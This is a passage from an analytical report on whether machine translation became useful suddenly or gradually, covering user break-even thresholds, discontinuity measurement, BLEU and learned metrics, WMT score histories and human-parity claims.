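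### Users with different break-even points

Even if every user has a sharp threshold, total use will jump only if many users have the same one, and they seldom do. In Parra Escartín and Arcedillo's experiment, output from the same system slowed one translator by 1.2 percent and sped another up by 56 percent. The difference between translators and readers can be greater still. One text in a Canadian government trial contained a long list of crop varieties, and the system put an unwanted French article in front of most of them. Church and Hovy point out that a reader could skim past the articles, while a post-editor had to delete each one and fix the capital letter after it.

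None of the translators in that trial wanted to keep using the system for the same texts. Scientists who read raw output at Oak Ridge and Euratom were much more favorable. In a 1972-73 survey, they described machine-translated texts as 21 percent unintelligible and said they took almost twice as long to read as original English. Yet 96 percent had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87 percent preferred it to a human translation that took three times as long to arrive.

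Suppose the quality at which machine translation becomes worth using varies among users along a bell curve, with a mean of 50 on some quality scale and a standard deviation of 10. If quality rises by two points a year, the share of users for whom it is worth using grows from 16 to 84 percent in ten years. The growth follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fastest in the middle. If the standard deviation were one point, the same growth would take one year.

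A sudden gain in quality can also cause a jump in usefulness if it happens near the level that many users need. Gaining ten points at once raises the share of users whose needs are met from 50 to 84 percent if quality starts at 50, but only from 0.1 to about 2 percent if it starts at 20. The "inflection point" in a later model of competition between AI and workers is likewise a level of quality at which the effect on people changes.

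*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, calls the general argument "payoff thresholds". Boats may improve steadily, for example, but at some point one can reach the next island. The review's main reply is that people see valuable thresholds coming. If the reward for crossing one is large, developers will spend more to cross it early, until the extra cost offsets much of the gain. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The Spanish company is at least a small example of such early investment, since it had spent over three years adapting its rule-based system to one client's texts before the experiment. The review also gives two other replies that are true of translators. People differ in skill, so no single level of quality counts as competing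 with humans, and machines usually assist people before they replace them.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* illustrates the case for abrupt change with nuclear fission. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases, on average, slightly less than one further neutron, and grows if it releases slightly more. Crossing that threshold has a dramatic effect because each fission can trigger others. The post-editing inequality doesn't involve a similar chain reaction, because one good translation doesn't bring about the next, except weakly, as when developers train a better system on users' corrections.

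Price, distribution and habit can change how many people use machine translation even when its quality stays the same. When the price falls to zero, everyone whose only objection was the price can start at once. A translation button in a browser reaches people who would never have looked for a translation program. Use can also lag behind quality, because translators who remember bad output may refuse to try a system that would now save them time, and a company may keep its old workflow until a contract runs out. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes a similar point about AI in general, that bottlenecks and decisions about deployment affect how fast it has an impact more than they affect how fast it improves. Word of mouth can produce an S-curve even among users with identical needs, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't show why people adopted the technology.

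### Measuring the size of a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate the size of a discontinuity. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new development takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of more than ten years substantial and those of more than 100 large. It calls a jump robust only if it clearly departs from an established trend. The leap Google claimed for neural translation in 2016 would be close to the ten-year threshold.

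AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) applied the method to 38 technological trends and found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of them and one of more than 100 years in 15. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are more of an upper limit than an estimate. Six of the trends measured how well a product did its job, which is the closest match to translation quality. Two of those six had a jump of more than ten years, and none had one of more than 100.

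The size of a jump depends on the measure and on the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a system translates 88, 89 and 90 percent of sentences correctly in three successive years and 95 percent in the fourth. Measured by sentences, the last step is five years of progress in one, a discontinuity of four years. The share of 20-sentence texts with no errors rises from 8 to 10, 12 and 36 percent, and against a straight-line trend the last step is a discontinuity of almost ten years. Treating the earlier trend as exponential, as AI Impacts tends to do in ambiguous cases, reduces that discontinuity to just under four years.

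Researchers have had a similar argument about "emergent" abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how the abilities are tested. An exact-match test gives no credit until the whole answer is right, but the probability the model assigns to each correct piece of the answer may have been rising smoothly.

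Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this explanation on two multiple-choice exams. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training error fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

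*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't object to all-or-nothing measures as such. These measures suit a publisher who can't print a page with an error in it, so the faster climb in scores is real for that publisher, though it is an artefact of the scoring for someone who only wants the gist.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the hypothesis of sudden usefulness, neural systems carried many users past their break-even points within a year or two, starting in 2016, while under the gradual hypothesis, users passed them one group after another, many of them before 2016.

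| Evidence | Sudden usefulness | Gradual usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores and human ratings | Quality steps up, or rises steadily past a level that many users need | Quality rises steadily, or steps up where few users have their break-even point |
| Experiments on post-editing | Most translators lose time with statistical output and save time with neural output | Many translators save time before 2016, and the saving grows with quality |
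| Records of use | Growth speeds up sharply soon after a language switches to neural translation | Growth starts earlier and shows no break at the switch |
| Natural experiments | Trade or earnings change at the switch, and hardly at all with earlier systems | Earlier systems already have effects, in proportion to their quality |
| Employment and pay | Demand for translators changes abruptly after 2016 | Demand and pay shift slowly, starting before 2016 |

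Quality scores can't settle the question alone, since a step in quality is compatible with both columns. Post-editing experiments from before 2016 are better evidence. If translators were already saving a lot of time with statistical or rule-based output, they had passed the break-even point before neural systems arrived. Records of use are most informative when they separate languages, because a smooth worldwide total could conceal jumps that happened in different years for different languages. Employment figures are harder to interpret because contracts, training and retirement delay the response, so even a sudden change in usefulness could show up as a slow decline in employment.

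If use jumped while the output stayed the same, that would suggest a change in price or distribution, such as AltaVista's launch of a free translation service in 1997.

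## Automatic quality scores from statistical to neural systems

Carroll's experiment for ALPAC needed 36 people to compare six translations. Developers who change a system every day can't wait for that, so Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM (2002) proposed BLEU, a score that a computer can calculate in seconds. It measures how much of a machine translation's wording also appears in a human translation of the same text. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, called BLEU the field's dominant measure and, on the whole, a benefit to it. Developers published BLEU scores for both statistical and neural systems, so the record covers the years before and after the 2016 change from one to the other.

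### How BLEU works

BLEU compares sequences of one to four consecutive words, called n-grams. For each length *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each distinct n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated seven times would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the".

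A system could still raise its precision by translating only the easy parts, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output is shorter, and 1 otherwise. The score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼.

Suppose the German sentence is *Es gibt kein Problem mit den Bremsen* and the reference is "There is no problem with the brakes". Four possible outputs score as follows, ignoring capitals and the full stop.

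| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives no problem with the brakes | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1 | 61.5 |
| There is a problem with the brakes | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 48.9 |
| Problem with the brakes | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 47.2 |
| The brakes are fine | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0.47 | 0 |

The last output is the best translation of the four but scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The second means the opposite of the original but scores 48.9. In practice, the program adds up the matches over a whole test set, usually thousands of sentences, before it calculates the precisions, so odd results for single sentences partly cancel out. A system that gets more words right and in the right order will usually score higher. But a missing "no" loses only a few matches, even in a brake manual, where the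 mistake could be dangerous.

### Why most scores can't be compared

A BLEU score depends on the number of reference translations, since each one gives the output more chances to match. Post scored the same English-to-Finnish output at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. The score also depends on tokenisation, the rules for splitting text into words. If the rules split "rich-text" at the hyphen, an output can match "text" even when it gets "rich" wrong. One German-to-English output scored 31.2 under a common tokenisation scheme and 33.0 under the official WMT scheme. Ignoring capitals raised the WMT score to 34.2.

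The effect can be much larger on unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives one sentence in written sign-language notation that scores 25.61 with the default tokenisation and 10.18 without it. The default splits symbols such as asterisks from their codes, so the symbols count as matching words.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that before 2015 researchers rarely copied scores from earlier papers. Those who did so later often compared scores without knowing how the earlier researchers had tokenised the text. A new method might claim a gain of one point, and a difference that small could come entirely from how the scores were calculated.

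The WMT 2014 English to German test set exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, because the organisers removed about a tenth of the material during the competition and restored it afterwards. Post found that many researchers didn't know this. He also couldn't establish exactly how some of the best-known neural papers had calculated their scores, including Google's from 2016 and Vaswani and colleagues' from 2017. A one-point difference between two entries in the series below could therefore mean nothing, but a four-point difference almost certainly reflects a closer match to the reference translations.

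### Scores on the WMT 2014 test set

Despite its faults, the 2014 test set has the longest useful record, because researchers kept using it for years. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) reported a score of 20.7 for the best statistical system on English to German. Their best single network scored 20.9, and a combination of eight networks scored 23.0. They also split compound words before scoring, which added 0.3 points when Post tried it on another system. Vaswani and colleagues listed Google's 2016 system at 24.6 for a single network and 26.3 for a combination. The later figures come from NLP-progress, an online list of leading published results.

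| Year | System | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best statistical systems | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| 2015 | Recurrent networks, several combined | 23.0 | 37.5 |
| 2016 | Google's recurrent networks, several combined | 26.3 | 41.2 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| 2018 | Transformer, trained at larger scale | 29.3 | 43.2 |
| 2018 | Transformer with back-translation | 35.0 | 45.6 |
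| 2020 | Much deeper Transformer | 30.1 | 43.8 |

The higher scores for French don't show that systems translated better into French than into German, because the two sets of scores come from different texts and references. German also has long compounds, case endings and verbs at the end of the clause, which create more ways for a translation to differ from the reference.

Neural translation started behind the best statistical systems. The network that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le described in 2014 scored 34.8 on English to French, above a basic phrase-based system at 33.3 but below the best statistical entry at 37.0. Within months, a group that included the same three researchers reached 37.5 by adding a way to handle rare words outside the system's vocabulary. After that, records fell quickly. In May 2017, researchers at Facebook published a network that beat Google's best single network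 on both language pairs and ran about ten times faster. The Transformer overtook it the following month, as Popescu-Belis recounts.

The jump to 35.0 in 2018 came mostly from additional training data. Facebook's researchers trained on hundreds of millions of sentences, many of them produced by back-translation, using an architecture that had scored 29.3 without this data. In back-translation, developers take ordinary text in the target language, here German, and have a machine translate it into English. They then train the main system to translate the machine's English back into the original German. The system therefore learns to write genuine German, even if the machine's English is clumsy.

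Comparing 35.0 with 20.7 is fairer than it may seem. Statistical systems had always learned from plain target-language text through their language models, while the first neural systems in this series learned only from translated pairs. Back-translation gave neural systems a similar advantage. The scores without back-translation are a better measure of what the Transformer itself contributed.

### Neural systems take the lead

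In the 2015 WMT competition, a neural system from the University of Montreal had the highest BLEU score for English to German, 24.9. It used a conventional language model to choose among its translations. Human judges found no clear difference between it and a statistical system from the University of Edinburgh. In 2016, Edinburgh entered its own neural system and won clearly, scoring 34.2 against 30.6 for its best statistical system.

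Popescu-Belis attributes Edinburgh's win to two additions to the basic network, back-translation and byte-pair encoding. Byte-pair encoding splits rare words into fragments that appear in the training data, so the network can build German compounds that do not appear there. Attention, the main invention behind the system, was already two years old. Neural systems took the lead in 2016 because they combined several improvements, while statistical systems had barely got better.

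Much of the gain came from better word order. Popescu-Belis reviews a comparison that used professional translators' corrections to classify the errors of English-to-German systems from a 2015 competition. The neural system made about 20 percent fewer mistakes in word choice and word endings than the statistical ones, and up to 50 percent fewer in word order, especially with German verbs. BLEU is sensitive to word-order errors because one misplaced verb breaks several matching word sequences.

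### How big was the step?

Judging the size of the jump to neural systems requires knowing how much scores rose each year before they arrived, and the 2014 test set doesn't show that. The best substitute is a chart from a 2016 talk, *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau*, by Rico Sennrich, who worked on the University of Edinburgh's neural system. He compared Edinburgh's English-to-German systems from each year, all on the WMT 2013 test set. The phrase-based system rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 21.5 in 2016. Another statistical system, which used sentence structure, rose from 19.4 to 22.1. The 2016 neural system scored 24.7.

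By the AI Impacts method, the size of the discontinuity depends heavily on which older system provides the baseline.

| Baseline | Gain per year, 2013–2016 | Score in 2015 | Gain to neural system in 2016 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 0.4 | 20.8 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 8.8 years |
| Syntax-based | 0.9 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Better of the two each year | 0.6 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 years |

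The last row is the fairest measure of the research frontier because it compares the best system of one year with the best of the next. It shows a step of three or four years of progress, well short of the ten that AI Impacts calls substantial. The first row better reflects what users experienced. Google Translate was phrase-based until 2016, so people who relied on a service like it never benefited from Edinburgh's syntax-based systems. For them the step was about nine years, close to the ten-year leap that Google claimed.

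None of these figures is precise. If the phrase-based system had gained 0.3 points a year instead of 0.4, the same step would represent 13 years of progress, and three years of scores from one university are too few to distinguish the two rates with any confidence. The margin also depends on the test set. In 2016, Edinburgh's neural system beat its best statistical one by 2.6 points on the 2013 texts and by 3.6 on the 2016 competition texts.

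English-to-German scores fit a period of fast improvement lasting three or four years better than a single jump at the switch to neural systems. On the 2014 test set, the best score rose from 20.7 in 2014 to 28.4 in 2017, or about 2.6 points a year. That is more than four times Edinburgh's earlier rate of 0.6, although the test sets differ. Excluding results that used back-translation, the best score then reached 30.1 by 2020, which is again about 0.6 points a year. French scores followed a different timetable, with most of the gain in 2016, none in 2017 and another rise in 2018.

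Laboratories improved their networks from one paper to the next during this fast period, but users of an online service got part of that improvement all at once, when the company replaced the whole system. Moving from the best statistical system of 2014 to Google's single network of 2016 would have added 3.9 points. Google's actual service used different training data, so its users may have gained more or less than that.

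For other language pairs, the gain from switching to neural systems could be much smaller, or there could be none. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and phrase-based systems on the same English-Spanish data. With about 386 million words, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based one 28.4, but adding a large language model raised the phrase-based score to 30.4. The remaining lead of 0.7 points is about a year's progress at Edinburgh's rate. With only 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. For a language with few existing translations, switching to a neural system in 2016 would have made translations much worse.

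Quality also depended on the kind of text. Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation quality fell quickly when a text differed from the training material. In another comparison from Popescu-Belis's review, covering nine translation directions at WMT 2016, neural systems struggled with sentences of more than 40 words. News from English into German was close to the best case for neural systems, because training data was plentiful and the older systems handled word order poorly.

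### What BLEU undervalues

BLEU also favours some types of system over others. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared the commercial rule-based system Systran with two statistical systems and found that BLEU badly underestimated Systran's quality as people judged it. A statistical system's phrases often come from translations of the same kind as the reference, and its developers commonly adjusted its settings to maximise BLEU. The wording that linguists choose for a rule-based system may be good English and still match the reference less often.

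Comparing the BLEU scores of the rule-based systems of the 1990s with those of the statistical systems of the 2000s would therefore exaggerate the progress between them. BLEU may instead understate the improvement from the move to neural systems in 2016, because most neural systems learned to predict the next word rather than to maximise BLEU, and they rephrase more freely than systems that assemble stored phrases.

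BLEU also becomes less informative as translations improve. Among weak systems, most mismatches with the reference translation are errors, such as "It gives no problem" for "There is no problem". Among strong systems, a growing share are legitimate alternatives, such as "The brakes are fine" for "There is no problem with the brakes", and the difference in matches then reflects only which wording the reference translator chose. A two-point gain at a score of 20 may therefore mean something quite different from one at 40, which is another reason to be careful with "years of progress".

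### Learned metrics and their faults

Since a computer can't tell a paraphrase from an error by comparing words, researchers turned to networks that compare meanings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, fed the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference into a network already trained on text in many languages. The network represents each as a vector, and a further layer turns the vectors into a score. They trained the system on translations that people had rated until its scores came close to those ratings. It can give "The brakes are fine" a high score because the sentence's vector is similar to the reference's, even though the two share few words. Some later versions don't need a reference.

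One fault of learned metrics is that developers can exploit them. A system can produce many translations of each sentence, score them all with a metric and keep the one that scores highest. The result will do well on that metric and similar ones, whether or not readers prefer it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace it.

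Errors in the reference can also mislead a metric. *REBEAL* (2026) deliberately damaged reference translations in seven ways and re-ranked nine systems each time. Five kinds of damage reversed the order of at most two of the 36 pairs of systems. Swapping names reversed eight pairs under chrF, a relative of BLEU that compares sequences of letters, but only two or three under two of the newest learned metrics. References in the wrong language hardly changed chrF's ranking but did change the learned metrics' rankings.

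The same COMET score can also indicate different quality in different languages. The programme for the 2026 competition, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes a paper on correcting a bias between Indian scripts caused by how COMET splits text into pieces. This resembles BLEU's tokenisation problem but is harder to detect, because nobody can check a learned score by counting matching words.

By 2026, the older learned metrics had lost much of their advantage. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, reproduces results from that year's WMT comparison of metrics. The table shows agreement with human ratings for individual translations and for whole systems, where 1 is perfect agreement.

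| Metric | Individual translations | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, a large language model acting as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU with uniform tokenisation | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET, a later and larger relative of COMET | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |

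COMET still did better than BLEU on individual translations but was slightly worse at ranking systems, and its larger successor was worse on both. One likely reason is that their developers trained them on ratings of older, weaker translations, in which errors were easier to find. The references may also have helped BLEU. WMT (2026) announced that any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed. Such references share more wording with machine output than independent human translations do.

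### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best evaluators in that comparison were large language models, which can identify errors, classify them and rate their severity. Tencent's own version, TransRubric, checks translations against a written list of error types and scores them from 0 to 100. On 651 translations between Chinese and English, it agreed with an expert standard on which of two translations was better in 59.9 percent of cases. Ten professional annotators averaged 54.7 percent, though three of them scored higher than TransRubric. These low rates suggest that the differences between good translations have become small.

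Differences between systems are easier to see on harder texts. On FLORES-200, a widely used set of sentences translated into about 200 languages, *Hy-MT3* reports scores of 89.1 for Microsoft's commercial translation service and 95.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for pairs of English with 31 other languages. On the texts from WMT 2026, the same two systems score 66.5 and 89.5, which widens the gap from 6 points to 23. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had already called for harder tests in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...".

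The ranking of the strongest models depends on the judge. TransRubric averages scores given by two language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first on the WMT 2026 texts with 92.6, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with 91.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 89.5. With a different judge, Qwen ranks first by 0.05 points and all three are within two points of each other. Tencent's figures support the claim that large language models are well ahead of the older commercial services on hard texts, but they don't show which large language model is best.

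No one can extend the series from 2014 to these results, because WMT uses new texts every year and the scale is different. WMT (2026) also planned to have no human reference for many language pairs, which rules out BLEU in its usual form. The organisers decided against publishing a preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have people judge nearly every entry. The large recent lead on WMT texts could come from a leap or from steady gains since 2020, and we can't tell which from these scores.

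In the years for which BLEU gives a continuous record, gains were only partly smooth. The best English-to-German score rose every year from 2014 to 2018, and by the fairest baseline the 2016 step equaled only three or four years of progress. But the score rose about four times as fast between 2014 and 2017 as it had before, and users of phrase-based services received several years of that progress on the day their provider switched to a neural system.

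## Human ratings and the claims of parity with translators

When Google replaced the phrase-based system behind Google Translate in 2016, its researchers used human ratings as well as BLEU to evaluate the new neural system. For *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Yonghui Wu and colleagues asked people fluent in both languages to rate three translations of the same sentence side by side: one from the phrase-based system, one from the neural system and one from a human translator. The test covered six translation directions, with 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news websites for each.

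Raters scored every translation from 0 to 6. A translation earned a 6 if its meaning matched the source completely and its grammar was correct, a 4 if it kept most of the meaning, even with grammar mistakes, a 2 if it missed significant parts, and a 0 if it was nonsense.

| Direction | Old system | Neural system | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
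| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Google's headline claim, that its neural system cut translation errors by about 60 percent, comes from the fifth column. The paper gives no formula, but all six figures are consistent with the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the neural system closed. From English to Spanish, for example, the neural system scored 0.543 points higher than the old one and human translators scored 0.619 points higher, so the neural system closed about 87 percent of the gap.

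This figure is based on ratings, not a count of errors. It takes the human translators' score as the standard, although they also scored below the maximum of 6. Measured against a perfect score, the neural system removed between a quarter and a half of the old system's shortfall. The percentages are also sensitive to small changes in the human score where the old system was already close to it. If the French-to-English translators had scored just 0.1 points higher, Google's 83 percent would have been 65 percent.

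Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the human translators' imperfect scores, including ambiguous sentences, uncalibrated raters and translators of varying skill. They also printed ratings they disagreed with, such as a 6 for a phrase-based translation that had grammar mistakes and changed the meaning. Another example shows that neural systems could produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. In the source text, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors. The phrase-based system translated this correctly and scored 5, while the neural system scored 2 for a fluent translation in which the events had attracted them.

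Raters saw each sentence alone, which hides some errors. German *Bremsen* can mean brakes or horseflies, so a rater who sees only *Die Bremsen waren schlimm* has to accept both "The brakes were terrible" and "The horseflies were terrible", even if the sentence comes from a garage's letter, where horseflies would make no sense. Raters who see single sentences also can't notice that a system has translated the same term in three ways or changed "she" to "he" halfway down the page. The Google paper described its test sentences as relatively simple and left longer texts to future work.

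### The 2016 step in ratings and in BLEU

A smaller test in the same paper measured both BLEU and human ratings. On 500 English-to-French sentences from WMT 2014, replacing the best phrase-based system with a combination of eight neural networks raised BLEU from 37.0 to 40.35. The average rating rose from 3.87 to 4.46, which closed 62 percent of the gap to the human translators' 4.82. Google then trained the networks further to raise BLEU directly. BLEU rose another 0.81 points, but the rating fell to 4.44. If the rating had kept rising with BLEU at the earlier rate, it would have gone up by about 0.14.

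The sample was small, and the paper acknowledges that raters may not notice so slight a change. But developers had spent years tuning statistical systems for BLEU. If some of their gains were of this kind, people saw less progress before 2016 than BLEU scores indicated, and the switch to neural systems brought a larger improvement in human ratings than the three to nine years of progress that Edinburgh's BLEU scores suggest.

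It is hard to say how much larger this gain was than earlier ones. Google's neural system scored an average of 0.44 points higher than its phrase-based system across the six translation directions. If that exceeded the progress of the previous ten years, as Google claimed, the phrase-based system must have gained less than 0.44 points since 2006, but Google's paper has no ratings from 2006 on this scale. Carroll's 1966 ratings are a very crude substitute. His undergraduates rated machine translations below human ones by a third of the scale. Google's phrase-based system trailed human translations by 11 percent of the scale, and its neural system by 4 percent. If the gap between Carroll's ratings and those of the phrase-based system closed evenly over fifty years, the 2016 gain equals about 17 years of earlier progress. If all of that progress came after 1990, the gain equals about nine years.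 The languages, texts, raters and scales all differ, so this comparison is compatible with Google's claim but can't confirm it.

### Two claims of parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the Chinese source, one sentence at a time, and scored it from 0 to 100. The best system and the professional translation Microsoft had commissioned both averaged about 69.

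A weakness of this definition is that careless or inexpert raters add noise that hides differences, and a hidden difference counts as parity. Two replies the same year tested whether something like this had happened.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave Microsoft's translations to professional translators and asked which of two versions was better, in either meaning or fluency. Each translator judged some texts sentence by sentence and others as whole articles.

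| Question and unit | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professionals compared single sentences for meaning, they showed no statistically significant preference between the human and machine translations, so Microsoft's result held for single sentences. When they compared whole documents for meaning, they preferred the human translation. They preferred it for fluency in both cases.

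The second reply was *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Toral, Castilho and colleagues. They noted that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences came from English articles translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and closer to the structure of its source, so it is easier to translate back into English. Raters clearly preferred the human translation for sentences first written in Chinese, but found no clear difference for the others. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and distinguished more sharply between human and machine output.

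All three objections to the 2018 claim were valid. Context and the origin of the texts each changed the result, and expert raters saw a difference that others tended to miss. Toral's group also found faults in the human translations, and a weak human translation is easier to match.

The next claim came from Charles University in Prague, whose Czech system CUBBITT had entered the 2018 WMT competition. Raters there gave it about 84 points out of 100 for English-to-Czech news, against 80 for a professional agency's reference translation. That test also used isolated sentences, so Popel, Tomkova and colleagues ran another in which raters saw the surrounding text, reported in *Transforming machine translation* (2020). CUBBITT still preserved meaning better than the agency did. The human translations were more fluent, although most participants in a separate test struggled to tell the two apart.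 The Czech result is therefore stronger than Microsoft's but narrower, because it concerns only accuracy in English-to-Czech news, compared with one agency's work.

### Counting errors instead of giving marks

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) records what a rater objected to, which a single mark out of 100 doesn't show. A professional translator reads the text in context, highlights each error, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then converts the errors into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google, 2021) uses a version of MQM in which a minor error usually counts for one point and a major one for five, while a minor punctuation error counts for a tenth of a point.

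In the earlier example, *Es gibt kein Problem mit den Bremsen*, the translation "It gives no problem with the brakes" might lose one point for an awkward phrase. "There is a problem with the brakes" loses five because it reverses the meaning. "The brakes are fine" might lose none, although it scores 0 under BLEU.

Freitag's group had professionals reassess the leading systems from WMT 2020 this way. Two human translations from English into German averaged 0.75 and 0.91 penalty points per segment, while the best machine translation averaged 2.02. The official ranking, based on crowd workers' ratings, had shown no such clear gap. One likely reason, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), is that crowd workers tended to mark down human translations that departed from the reference and to favour literal machine output.

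By this stricter method, machines had not reached parity with translators in 2020, but four years later they ranked above many of the human references. WMT's organisers have MQM raters assess the human reference alongside the machine translations, without assuming it is correct, and *REBEAL* collected the reference's place in each ranking.

| Year | Direction | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
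|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 42% |
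| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

A small difference in quality can move a rank a long way, so the change between 2023 and 2024 may be less abrupt than it looks. The Spanish reference came eighth in 2024 even though fewer than a fifth of its segments had errors. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, judged English-to-Spanish translation that year close to flawless. In WMT's official 2024 ranking, which used a marks-based method, human references were in the leading group for seven of 11 language pairs. The Chinese-to-English reference of 2023 came 12th of 16, which shows how much depends on who made the human translation.

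Experts also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's annotations with those from a more detailed procedure. WMT's annotators marked only 21 percent of the errors that the detailed procedure found, while the detailed procedure found 90 percent of theirs. When the study's own annotators used WMT's method, they marked 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from the annotators rather than the method. Some of the extra errors may be trivial, but a translation with no marked errors could still contain several.

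### The rankings of 2025 and 2026

WMT 2025 addressed the earlier objections to parity claims, at least in its design. The test texts were whole documents originally written in the source language, and the organisers chose them for their difficulty. For most language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation, in which they highlighted major and minor errors and then scored each segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. The human reference translation was in the leading group for six of the 15 pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for 14 of 16 pairs, and matched or beat the human translation in ten.

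| Direction (WMT 2025) | Human reference | Best machine | Tenth-best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 82.0 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 69.1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.3 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 51.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 39.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 3.7 |
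| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 72.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2.8 |

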